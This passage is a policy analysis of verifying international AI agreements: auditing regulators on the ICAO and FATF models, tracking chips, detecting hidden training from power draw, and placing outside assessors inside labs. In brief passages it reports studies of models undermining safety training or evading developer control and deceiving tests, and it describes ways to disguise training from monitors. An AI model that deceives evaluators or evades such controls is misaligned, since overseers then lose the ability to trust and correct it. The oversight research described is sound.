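Governments are better at passing aviation laws than at fixing the problems their inspectors find. Over ten years, the average score for technical staff rose by almost 15 points, while the average score for resolving problems rose by only 2.

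ICAO records a finding for each unsatisfactory answer, and the state draws up a corrective action plan. The finding stays open until ICAO verifies the correction. ICAO can check a new regulation from its headquarters, but it has to send a team to see whether inspectors apply it. Nigeria scored 70.12 per cent in 2023, and a team returned in April 2026 to check its corrective work, as allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports. The score then rose to 91.45 per cent, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. Such visits concentrate on old findings, so they are much better at confirming improvements than at discovering new faults.

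If a state's oversight is so weak that it creates an immediate risk, ICAO declares a *significant safety concern* without waiting for a plan, whatever the state's overall score. ICAO's *USOAP Results* explains that the concern is about the regulator and does not necessarily mean that a particular airline or airport is unsafe. ICAO gives the details to all its members, which can then decide how to protect their own passengers.

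By the end of 2024, ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 members at least once. The average score was 68.67 per cent, and it reached 69 per cent in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. ICAO has no fixed audit cycle because it chooses states by risk, considering their earlier results and volume of air traffic. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) lists 20 audits and other activities in 2025, along with 7 postponements. Even if all 20 had been full audits of different states, ICAO would need almost ten years at that rate to audit every member. In 2025, ICAO identified 2,862 findings and closed 985. The programme's new head sees a need to explore time limits for old results, but ICAO has not decided on any.

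AI regulators would need frequent audits, because a ten-year-old audit would be worthless. Only a few states host frontier developers, so an AI organisation could audit those states every year and the others less often.

### How FATF members assess one another

FATF gives each country two sets of ratings. *Technical compliance* is whether the country has the laws and institutions that FATF's 40 Recommendations require. *Effectiveness* is whether those laws and institutions work. Assessors judge it against 11 outcomes, such as supervisors making banks manage their risks. A country can do well on technical compliance and badly on effectiveness.

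The assessors are officials from other governments. Under FATF's (2022) procedures for the current round, a team usually has five or six assessors, including legal, financial and law enforcement experts. The table shows the steps of a typical evaluation, based on the October 2024 update of those procedures.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 months before the visit | The government submits its laws and explains its main risks |
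| 6 months before | The assessors propose which areas need most attention |
| 5 months before | The assessors send a first draft on technical compliance |
| 4 months before | The government submits evidence of results |
| Visit of 13 to 16 working days | The assessors question officials and private firms |
| At least 29 weeks after the visit | The plenary, a meeting of all members, discusses the report |

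The assessors can meet banks without a government official in the room, which makes it easier for bankers to criticise their regulator. After the visit, the government comments on two drafts, and reviewers from other countries check whether the ratings match the evidence, but they cannot change anything themselves. The plenary then discusses the report for three or four hours, mostly on about five disputed issues, and can change it by consensus.

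Countries then have three years to correct their deficiencies, and the full cycle lasts six years (FATF, 2022). Most countries report on their own progress. Those with larger problems face closer analysis, and the weakest go to a special review group and may be publicly listed as a result. The first FATF-led reports of the new round covered Belgium and Malaysia, and FATF adopted them in October 2025 (FATF, 2025).

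Auditing national regulators costs an international organisation little. FATF had a yearly budget of €12.9 million and 71 staff, according to AML Intelligence's *FATF grows its budget by €1M to €12.9M last year*. But governments also lend the assessors, and the advance version of FATF's procedures would have required members that lent too few to pay the equivalent cost.

The process is also slow, with more than 14 months between the government's first submission and the plenary. AI systems took far less time than that to solve Britain's hardest cyber range. An AI organisation could keep FATF's thorough evaluation for laws and institutions, which change slowly, and send a smaller team every few months to check the regulator's recent decisions.

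### A worked audit of an AI regulator

Suppose the organisation writes 25 questions for each of eight areas, and a state answers 150 of the 200 satisfactorily. Under ICAO's formula, the state would score 75 per cent, which is above the world average in aviation.

| Area | Satisfactory answers out of 25 | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Law and coverage | 24 | 96 |
| Regulator's duties and independence | 23 | 92 |
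| Technical staff | 19 | 76 |
| Registration of developers and models | 22 | 88 |
| Testing before use | 21 | 84 |
| Incident reporting | 20 | 80 |
| Inspections | 18 | 72 |
| Sanctions | 3 | 12 |
| **Total** | **150 out of 200** | **75** |

This state has a good law and a regulator that can find violations but can do almost nothing about them. This is hard to see in the average because high scores in some areas offset low scores in others. A developer cares about the chance that a violation will lead to a penalty, which requires both an inspection that finds it and a regulator that can punish it. If we treat the area scores as probabilities, which is a very rough approximation, that chance is 0.72 × 0.12, or about 8.6 per cent. A $100 million fine would then cost a cheating developer $8.6 million on average, so the developer would still profit if skipping the tests saved it $10 million.

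The average also gives the government an incentive to make easier improvements instead of fixing its sanctions system. Raising the number of satisfactory answers on sanctions from 3 to 15 would bring the total to 81 per cent, but it might take a new law and a fight with the industry. The government could gain the same six percentage points by improving 12 of the 28 unsatisfactory answers in the other areas, some of which may need only a new form or a training manual.

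A minimum score for each area works better than a different kind of average. A geometric mean, which multiplies the eight scores and takes the eighth root, penalises uneven results, but this state would still get about 66 per cent. The organisation could require 75 per cent overall and at least 60 per cent, or 15 answers, in every area. It could also name a few core questions that a state must always pass, such as whether the regulator can stop a developer from using a dangerous system. The state in the example would then fail until it fixed its sanctions. The published result should show the state's lowest area score next to its average.

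ICAO has partial versions of these safeguards. It publishes scores by area and element, calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety, and can declare a significant safety concern. FATF avoids the problem by rating each recommendation and outcome separately.

The wording of audit questions matters as much as how the answers are scored. A regulator can easily satisfy a question about whether the law allows fines, but it needs a record of enforcement to answer what happened after each of the last ten violations. A small state with one compliant developer may have no violations to show, so auditors could give its regulator an invented case and watch how the staff handle it.

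### What auditors would find today

Auditors of the United States would first have to decide whom to audit, because the federal testing scheme is voluntary and the binding duties on frontier developers are in state laws. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) compares three of these laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. FATF assessors count only measures in force by the end of their visit. Under that rule, the New York and Illinois laws would not count in an audit visit that ended in December 2026.

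The table compares the main duties and fines in California, New York, the EU and China.

| Rules | First report of a serious incident | Outside checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No audit duty | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | No audit duty | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
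| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office can test models or appoint experts to do it | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China's AI and cybersecurity rules | 1 to 4 hours for serious cybersecurity incidents | Security assessment before certain public services launch | 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law |

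The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois's SB 315 is the first American state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, though the audits don't begin until 2028.

California would do well on transparency, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers. It would do worse on inspections and technical staff. The state's emergency services office receives incident reports and the attorney general can sue, but neither routinely tests models. Auditors could also check how the law applies to a known case. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's models entered Australian government websites in June. But its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so an intrusion that hurt nobody may not have had to be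 reported.

The EU has stronger powers on paper. Since August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers. The auditors would ask how often the office has used these powers and how many of its staff can test a frontier model without the developer's help. They would also ask how it checks what happens inside laboratories in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

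China's deadlines are the shortest, but they were written for cybersecurity incidents and may not cover a model that evades its developer's control. Its main rules on generative AI exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public, which leaves the same gap as a testing duty that begins at release. Much of the security assessment concerns prohibited content. A Chinese regulator could therefore enforce its rules strictly and still miss a model's dangerous ability to break into networks.

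The fines differ even more than the deadlines. California and New York place their heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of that threshold. For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. An audit that checked only whether a regulator can impose fines would rate the US states and the EU the same.

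### How audits go wrong

Governments can satisfy auditors by passing laws they barely enforce. FATF (2022) reviewed 120 jurisdictions and found that 76 per cent had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but only 10 per cent had effective supervision. On rules against anonymous shell companies, 52 per cent had adequate laws and 9 per cent were substantially effective. FATF blamed a "tick box" approach. In 2025, FATF reported that 69 per cent of assessed jurisdictions had major or structural deficiencies in investigating, prosecuting and convicting people who finance terrorism.

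Auditing may encourage countries to pass new laws, because that is the quickest way to improve a rating. ICAO found that regulators of air navigation often write guidance that mirrors the audit questions instead of explaining what inspectors should check. Auditors of AI regulators could keep some questions secret until the visit and choose which of the regulator's cases to examine.

Other regulators try to enforce the rules but lack the staff. ICAO found that 63 per cent of states had not made sure that their aerodrome regulators had enough people, and 75 per cent had not fully carried out training plans for technical staff. A regulator in this position tends to rely on the firms it supervises. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people before regulators grounded the aircraft in 2019. Frontier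 AI developers pay far more than most regulators can, so regulators will be strongly tempted to accept the developers' test results. The auditors could give the regulator's staff a model with a planted flaw and see whether they find it, since counting qualifications would reveal little about whether the staff can test models themselves.

The organisation may have trouble finding auditors. ICAO had 114 on its list at the end of 2024, only 14 of them qualified in accident investigation, and it depends on states to lend experts. For AI, the people best able to judge an American regulator may have a conflict of interest because they work for American developers or for China.

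Borrowing experts from other governments also gives assessors a reason to be lenient. If country A assesses country B this year and B will assess A next year, both gain by being generous. FATF has enough members to avoid such pairings, but an AI organisation might have only a few members with enough expertise. Rivals might instead be too harsh. A Chinese assessor might treat the United States unfairly, or the American government might claim that this had happened. A team drawn from several states without frontier developers, with technical help from the organisation's permanent staff, would reduce both risks.

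At FATF, the assessed country negotiates with its assessors over two drafts before the plenary. The plenary decides by consensus, so a country cannot easily raise its own rating there without broad support, but an overly generous draft is also hard to correct. FATF keeps its deliberations confidential because it considers this essential to consensus (FATF, 2025), so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a rating changed because of new evidence or a political favour. An AI organisation could publish the assessors' original ratings beside the final ones and explain each difference.

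Powerful members can also tolerate poor ratings. In its annual report for 2023–24, FATF noted that seven members with more than half of the world's GDP scored below 50 per cent on rules for lawyers, accountants and other "gatekeepers". The seven must include the United States and China, because no seven members could produce that much without both. FATF deserves credit for publishing the figure, but neither country has ever been on its grey list, which names jurisdictions that have promised to correct serious deficiencies. An AI organisation would face this problem at its first audit, because the same two countries host most of what it would need to check.

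### Whether ratings predict performance

ICAO offers some evidence that its audits improve safety. It compared the actual number of fatal accidents with a projection that assumed traffic grew while the accident rate stayed at the lowest level recorded between 1975 and 1999. The actual number was well below the projection. But aircraft and navigation technology also improved after 1999, and ICAO credits these and other changes along with the audits. The comparison also does not show whether states with higher audit scores had fewer accidents than similar states with lower scores.

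The scores also change more between audits than one would expect if they measured a lasting ability. Among repeat audits from 2014 to 2024, 50 produced a higher score, by about 21 points on average, and 39 produced the same or a lower score, with an average fall of about 15 points. Some regulators probably did get much better or worse, but part of the change may have nothing to do with safety, because auditors differ and ICAO revises its questions.

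Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J. C. Sharman tested compliance with financial rules more directly in *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants, they emailed thousands of firms in more than 180 countries and asked for help setting up companies whose owners would be hard to trace. International standards required the firms to ask for identification, but nearly half of those that replied did not ask for proper documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rule more often than firms in rich countries. The experiment shows that a country's reputation can be a poor predictor of what its firms do, although it did not test FATF's ratings themselves.

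The organisation could run similar tests between audits. Its staff could try to rent a large number of chips from a data centre without the required licence, or send a regulator a realistic incident report and measure how long it takes to respond. If states with high audit ratings did no better on these tests than the others, the audit questions would need to change. Incident counts would be a poor substitute for the tests, because a good regulator hears about more incidents than a negligent one and may look worse as a result.

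Even a well-designed audit of a regulator depends on what the regulator knows. If a developer hides a training run from its own government, or the government helps to hide it, the auditors could find competent staff and apparently complete files but no record of the run.

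## Checking developers and data centres

A developer that hides a training run from its regulator still needs chips, electricity and staff, so the organisation can look for evidence of all three. It has to check claims about how many AI chips each party holds, what the large clusters of chips are doing, whether outsiders tested the model the developer actually uses, and whether the required safeguards are running. Developers can report on all of this themselves, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

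*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The available methods fit these categories fairly well. Oversight-based methods depend on people who can visit sites, read records and question staff. Proof-based methods depend on records that an outsider can recompute or check mathematically. Infrastructure-based methods depend on equipment such as power meters, network devices and security features in the chips.

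| Claim | Oversight | Proof | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips held | Sales records, site visits | A signed identity from each chip | Location checks, satellite images |
| Use of clusters | Job logs, interviews | Re-running samples of declared work | Power meters, network taps |
| Model tested as declared | Assessors who watch the tests | Digital fingerprints, recomputed outputs | Chips that sign test results |
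| Safeguards running | Unannounced exercises | Tamper-evident records | Chips that certify which software ran |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the same methods into six layers. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that copy network traffic, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence services. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six. The scheme would cover only work that uses thousands of chips for months, which would exempt universities and small companies.

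Many of these ideas go back to Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit proposed that chips store occasional snapshots of a model during training. Inspectors would collect snapshots from a sample of chips and re-run parts of the training to check the developer's account. A registry would track the chips. Later researchers kept the registry and the re-running, but many prefer not to depend on chips controlled by the party being inspected.

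### Who holds the chips

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that so few companies make advanced chips that governments could demand their production and sales records and compare the totals with the number of chips at known sites. This works best for new chips from companies such as Nvidia. China would have to open its own chipmakers' records, and older chips have often changed hands without any record.

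*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ways to track chips after the first sale. The paper is written for the American agency that enforces export controls, but an international body could use the same methods. Most would take about a year to set up. They would rely on a central registry of serial numbers and owners. Inspectors could then pick chips at random and require the owner to send them to a nearby office within 24 to 48 hours, which is too little time to fetch them from another country.

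Small samples are enough to expose large diversions. If an owner has moved 10,000 of its 100,000 chips, 30 requests will include at least one missing chip with 96 per cent probability. If it has moved only 1,000, inspectors need about 300 requests to reach 95 per cent, by the same arithmetic as the 300 break-in attempts in the cyberattack standard. The burden on owners would be modest, because data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about nine a year for every 2,000 chips in a study that Avellar and Grunewald cite. But the method cannot detect unregistered chips.

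Another check uses response times to estimate where a chip is. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which uses a secret key from its manufacturer to answer. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Developing the software would cost less than $1 million, and running the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have built a basic version for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing its own. The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported American chips, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026. The method cannot locate chips that are in transit or in a warehouse, and a capable adversary may be able to distort the timing.

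Site visits are slower and more expensive, but they can settle doubts that the other methods raise. The owner first supplies an inventory and a map of the racks. Inspectors then choose machines at random, check their serial numbers against the inventory and photograph what they find. In 2026, American prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had shipped servers to China, then prepared for such a visit by labelling non-working replicas with the servers' serial numbers. Inspectors should therefore switch machines on and have the chips identify themselves with their secret keys.

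Visits to declared sites can also be falsely reassuring. Avellar and Grunewald recall that IAEA inspectors concentrated on particular facilities in Iraq and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s. The agency has since used a much wider range of information about each state. An AI organisation would similarly need to compare its findings from site visits with chip sales, electricity use and tips from staff.

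### How large a hidden training run would be

The number of missing chips that should worry inspectors depends on the training run they are trying to rule out. A run's length in days is the number of arithmetic operations it needs, divided by the product of the number of chips, the operations each chip sustains per second, and 86,400 (the seconds in a day). A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would take about 29 days on 100,000 older chips and draw 150 megawatts, if each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and needs 1.5 kilowatts.

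Nvidia's Blackwell chips, now common in large data centres, can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. If they sustain 40 per cent of that and need 2 kilowatts each, including cooling, the same run takes less than half as long.

| Operations | Chips | Duration | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 100,000 older | 29 days | 150 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 10,000 older | 290 days | 15 MW |
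| 10²⁶ | 100,000 Blackwell | 12 days | 200 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 10,000 Blackwell | 116 days | 20 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 1,000 Blackwell | 116 days | 2 MW |

A 200-megawatt site is very hard to hide because satellites can photograph its large grid connection and cooling plant during construction, and an electricity company usually knows about it. A 20-megawatt site is easy to see but hard to identify, because many ordinary data centres are that size. A 2-megawatt site can fit in an ordinary commercial building, and buying the chips may be easier to notice than the electricity use. Baker and colleagues use a price of $30,000 per H100, so 10,000 chips would cost $300 million and 1,000 would cost $30 million.

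Faster chips also leave less time to react. Inspectors who visit every three months could easily miss a 12-day run and would have to find it in the records afterwards. To respond before a cheat builds a lead, the members need some form of continuous monitoring at the largest sites.

A cheat could also spread its work across small sites, use more efficient algorithms, or train a forbidden model in a declared data centre while claiming to do something else. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) deliberately assumes that training across many small sites will be practical and that algorithms may improve quickly. The assumption about algorithms looks sound, because AI capabilities have required less compute over time, as Baker and colleagues note. Either development makes satellite images and electricity bills less useful. Chip records are more useful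 than these when work is spread across small sites, because someone still has to buy the chips, but better algorithms reduce the number a cheat needs. None of this evidence can expose misdeclared work in a data centre that inspectors already know about.

### What the clusters are doing

Electricity use can reveal some misdeclared work because a large training run makes a site's power draw rise and fall about once a second. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause together to exchange results. *Inference*, in which a finished model answers requests, does not produce this pattern.

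In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that nobody had published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) published some that October in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. They simulated a data centre's power use, including smaller background jobs, and wrote a program that follows the training rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. The program detected at least 96 per cent of training runs when the meter took at least two readings a second, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute observation. At that rate, every site would still produce about three false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine observations over longer periods.

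Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways to disguise the training. Only one worked, and its strongest version hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute observations. Over a full day, the program still caught at least 87 per cent of these disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93 to 267 per cent. If that held at full scale, the 12-day run in the table would take roughly three to six weeks. The results are encouraging, but they come from simulated data, and other work with a similar rhythm can trigger false alarms.

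Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a related idea by clamping a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recording 23.4 hours of current while the chip trained a small model, ran inference or sat idle. His program learned only what the permitted work looked like and flagged everything else, so nobody had to predict how a cheat might disguise training. It detected all 188 episodes of training that he hid among inference, typically within three seconds. Two earlier studies had trained programs to recognise training itself. Those programs were right 97 to 98 per cent of the time on undisguised work, but in one study the detection rate fell to 43 per cent for the hardest disguise.

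Kimpson's program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could respond only when many chips raise the alarm together, as should happen during a large training run, but Kimpson tested only one chip. The program also needs a recording of only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the program may treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and regularly run known training to check that the alarm still works.

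Power data are much worse at showing how much computing took place. A chip's power is roughly P = rF + P₀, where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P₀ covers idling, cooling and other overheads. An outside meter measures only P, and r varies with the kind of arithmetic and the data. Suppose a developer declares 100 units of work, and honest work could use between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy for each. An honest developer might then use up to 120 units of energy, so a dishonest one could do the declared work with 80 and use the other 40 for 50 units of hidden work. If inspectors re-ran the declared work and narrowed its range to between 0.95 and 1.05, at most 12.5 units of work could stay hidden, even if the hidden work used only 0.8 units of energy for each.

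Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the real ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. They calculated the most hidden work that a meter could not rule out, as a share of what the machine could do in the same time. In the worst case this limit was 1.16. It can exceed 1 because hidden work can use a faster kind of arithmetic than declared work. They also constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41. The limit fell to 0.059 when inspectors could re-run the declared work and impose further restrictions.

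Even 5.9 per cent of a very large site is a lot of computing. If the same shares applied to 100,000 Blackwell chips, 41 per cent would allow 10²⁶ hidden operations in about 11 days, and 5.9 per cent would allow them in about 78. The 41 per cent comes from a schedule that hid at least that much, while the 5.9 per cent is an upper limit under the strictest conditions. Such scattered capacity could be difficult to turn into a useful training run, but an organisation that wants to enforce a limit on total compute will need more than power meters.

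### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors can check declared work by repeating some of it. The developer keeps records of its programs, data and results, divided into segments, and inspectors re-run a random selection on computers they trust. By the same arithmetic as for missing chips, if 1 per cent of the segments are false, a sample of 300 will include at least one of them with 95 per cent probability. Re-running exposes false records but not work that the developer left out, so it works best together with power meters or devices that monitor the network.

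A *network tap* copies data as they pass between machines. Inspectors can place one inside a cluster, where it can reveal communication that does not fit the declared work, or at the data centre's outer connection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device for the outer connection that makes a fingerprint of everything entering or leaving, so that a separate cluster can later check the original data. This makes the results of hidden work harder to take out, though it does not directly stop the work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system that combines taps with other controls so that the parties do not have to trust the same chips.

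When inspectors re-run AI work to check it, even honest runs can give slightly different results, because computers round off numbers as they calculate and chips may add the same numbers in a different order. If inspectors accept approximate matches, a cheat can exploit the margin. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) showed that inspectors can reproduce a model's outputs exactly if they know enough about the original set-up and the software avoids certain operations. He also reproduced results across several types of Nvidia chip, so inspectors may not need the same hardware as the developer. The rounding errors then become useful evidence, because they depend on the hardware and software that produced them.

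Engineers are now building larger trials. The engineering firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is preparing a pilot that combines network taps and recomputation on a rack of H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, has put monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers and lets a government-funded team try to defeat it. The team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* called for this kind of adversarial exercise in 2024.

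A rack is still far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets demanding conditions for checks meant to ensure that a site does only inference, such as accounting for more than 95 per cent of its computation, and reports that no known prototype meets them. Large field trials would be a sensible next step. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* suggests that Australia, with 160 data centres and no frontier developers to protect, could host some of these trials and build the monitoring equipment into new sites.

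### Whether the tested model is the model in use

A developer could submit one version of its model for testing and deploy another. To prevent this, the testers can make a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. The developer records the string when testing begins. Later, inspectors compute it again from the model in use and compare the two strings. They can also record some of the model's answers to users and check, by Cankaya's method, that the tested version gives exactly the same answers.

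These checks have to run on computers that both sides trust. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests using several independent servers, run by different teams, so that an attacker has to compromise more than one. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. The developer would bring its model and records there, and the centre would confirm that they matched the earlier commitments and run the agreed tests. Only the results would leave the centre.

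Security features inside the chips could do part of this job. *Secure boot* lets a chip start only with approved system software. *Confidential computing* keeps data hidden while the chip processes them and produces a signed statement of which program ran. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have used confidential computing in a pilot for confidential safety tests. An essay in Lawfare argues that developers and testing bodies could apply it at scale today.

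Baker and colleagues are much more cautious, because researchers keep finding ways to break such features. For 2024, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The two views are compatible, because how secure the features must be depends on who might cheat. Today's features may be good enough for checking a company that cooperates with a testing institute and fears a scandal, but probably not for checking a government that controls the building, employs skilled hackers and perhaps makes the chips.

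Safeguards need continuing checks, because a developer can switch off a filter the day after a test. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, points out in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Inspectors could compare these records with the requirements, although the records can show only that a safeguard was running, not that it works. Inspectors could also send their own test requests to the public service without warning.

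### Assessors inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier. It adds that safety depends on procedures around the model, such as whether a company's monitoring covers every internal use. Outsiders can check these procedures only with access to the company's internal systems and staff.

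Such access grew quickly in 2026. In February and March, the non-profit evaluator METR assessed the risks of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to the unedited reasoning that the models write before they answer. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

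Anthropic went further in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with an agreed scope: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own safety training or the company's controls. They can look at training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will spend six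 weeks reviewing whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

OpenAI's terms include a secure workspace on its premises, a procedure for disputes, and waiting periods to limit conflicts of interest. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research also secured the right to say publicly what it could not see. This matters because a report that finds no problems means little unless readers know how much the assessors could examine.

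OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had promised assessors employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them.

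These arrangements show that outsiders can work inside a leading developer, but they fall far short of international inspection. Each company decided whom to admit and on what terms. METR and the others have no duty to report to foreign governments, and China would have little reason to rely on American assessors inside American companies. The organisation could use the same model if its members gave it the right to choose the assessors, set the scope of their work and keep them there when a company objects.

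AI Frontiers proposes the most intrusive version, called *whole-lab inspection*. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading companies, with permission to read messages, code, work logs and records of computer use. They could also question staff and examine the largest computing jobs. The proposal needs no new technology, because companies already keep most of these records. However, it would reveal a great deal to each government about the other's best laboratories. AI Frontiers argues that this would do less harm than it seems, because spies can already steal many of these secrets, but governments may not accept this.

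Employees can report violations that inspectors miss. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to the first Gemini models. If 287 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one will. If only ten people know, the chance is below 10 per cent. A government would choose those ten for their loyalty, and automation is reducing the number of people a secret project needs. Whistleblowing therefore works best against large projects, especially when the organisation offers anonymity, rewards and regular private interviews that make it harder to identify who spoke.

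### How soon the methods could be ready

| Method | Maturity in December 2026 | Cost | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records and chip registry | Records exist; no central registry | Mostly administration | About a year |
| Random return requests | Untried for AI chips | Shipping, storage and trained staff | About a year |
| Location by response time | Basic version on H100 chips | Under $1 million, then $2.5–12.5 million a year | About a year |
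| On-site inspections | Established in other fields | High labour costs | Short, once inspectors have legal access |
| Satellite images and electricity records | In use, but cannot identify the work | Low to moderate | Available now |
| Power meters that detect training | Test on one chip; simulation of a data centre | Simple meters, but up to one per chip | Months to build, after field trials |
| Network taps and re-running work | Pilots on single racks | Up to one tap per chip, plus trusted computers | A few years at scale |
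| New security features in chips | Some features on sale, but not secure enough | Up to $120 billion to replace four million chips | Several years |
| Resident assessors | Pilots at two companies | Mainly skilled staff | Weeks to months |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Established in other fields | Low | Available now |

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect separate devices, such as network taps, to be ready sooner than new chip features. With a focused effort, engineers might design and install them within months, whereas new chips would take years to replace the old ones. Baker and colleagues also see separate devices as the best way to adapt existing chips, although the most thorough taps would require changes to the equipment around them.

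The two groups disagree more about how far to rely on people. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as three full layers of verification, though they admit that nobody knows how reliable these are. Harack and colleagues would use staff as a parallel source of evidence, but would not let an agreement depend on them. AI Frontiers proposes relying mainly on human inspectors and starting at once. Its case is strong for laboratories that inspectors can enter, but for secret sites it depends on chip records, which do not yet cover all chips.

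An organisation that started in 2027 would therefore have to begin with chip registration, site visits, resident assessors and protected channels for staff. That year it could also install power meters at a few large sites, treat their alarms as reasons to ask questions, and use the results to improve the meters. Recomputation could follow as the pilots grow from racks to whole buildings.

The members could also choose rules they can check with the evidence they can get. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training compute as a stand-in for better safety rules that nobody yet knows how to write. But a limit on total operations is hard to verify, because inspectors must account for nearly everything a cluster does. A rule that certain data centres may run models but not train them is easier to verify, because power meters are better at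 detecting training than at measuring its amount. An early agreement could reserve the largest sites for inference and allow large training runs only at a few sites where assessors work full time.

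## Protecting secrets during inspections

An assessor who works full time at a training site learns whether the developer is keeping the agreement, but she may also see how it trains its models, how it guards them and which government agencies use its chips. A state that expects this information to reach a rival will probably refuse to admit her.

### Why states refuse inspections that could help them

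*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls this problem the *transparency-security trade-off*. In the paper's model, one state can arm in secret, and its rival can respond with sanctions, an attack or more weapons. An arms control agreement would save both states money. The first state can admit inspectors, which makes cheating easier to detect but may also help the rival in a conflict. Inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the rival would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

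In the earlier compliance example, a penalty of 5.6 per period deterred a patient state if inspectors had a 0.2 chance of detecting cheating. Suppose the agreement is worth 10 to the inspecting side. That side will break it if the secrets it learns are worth more than 10. The figures in the table are illustrative.

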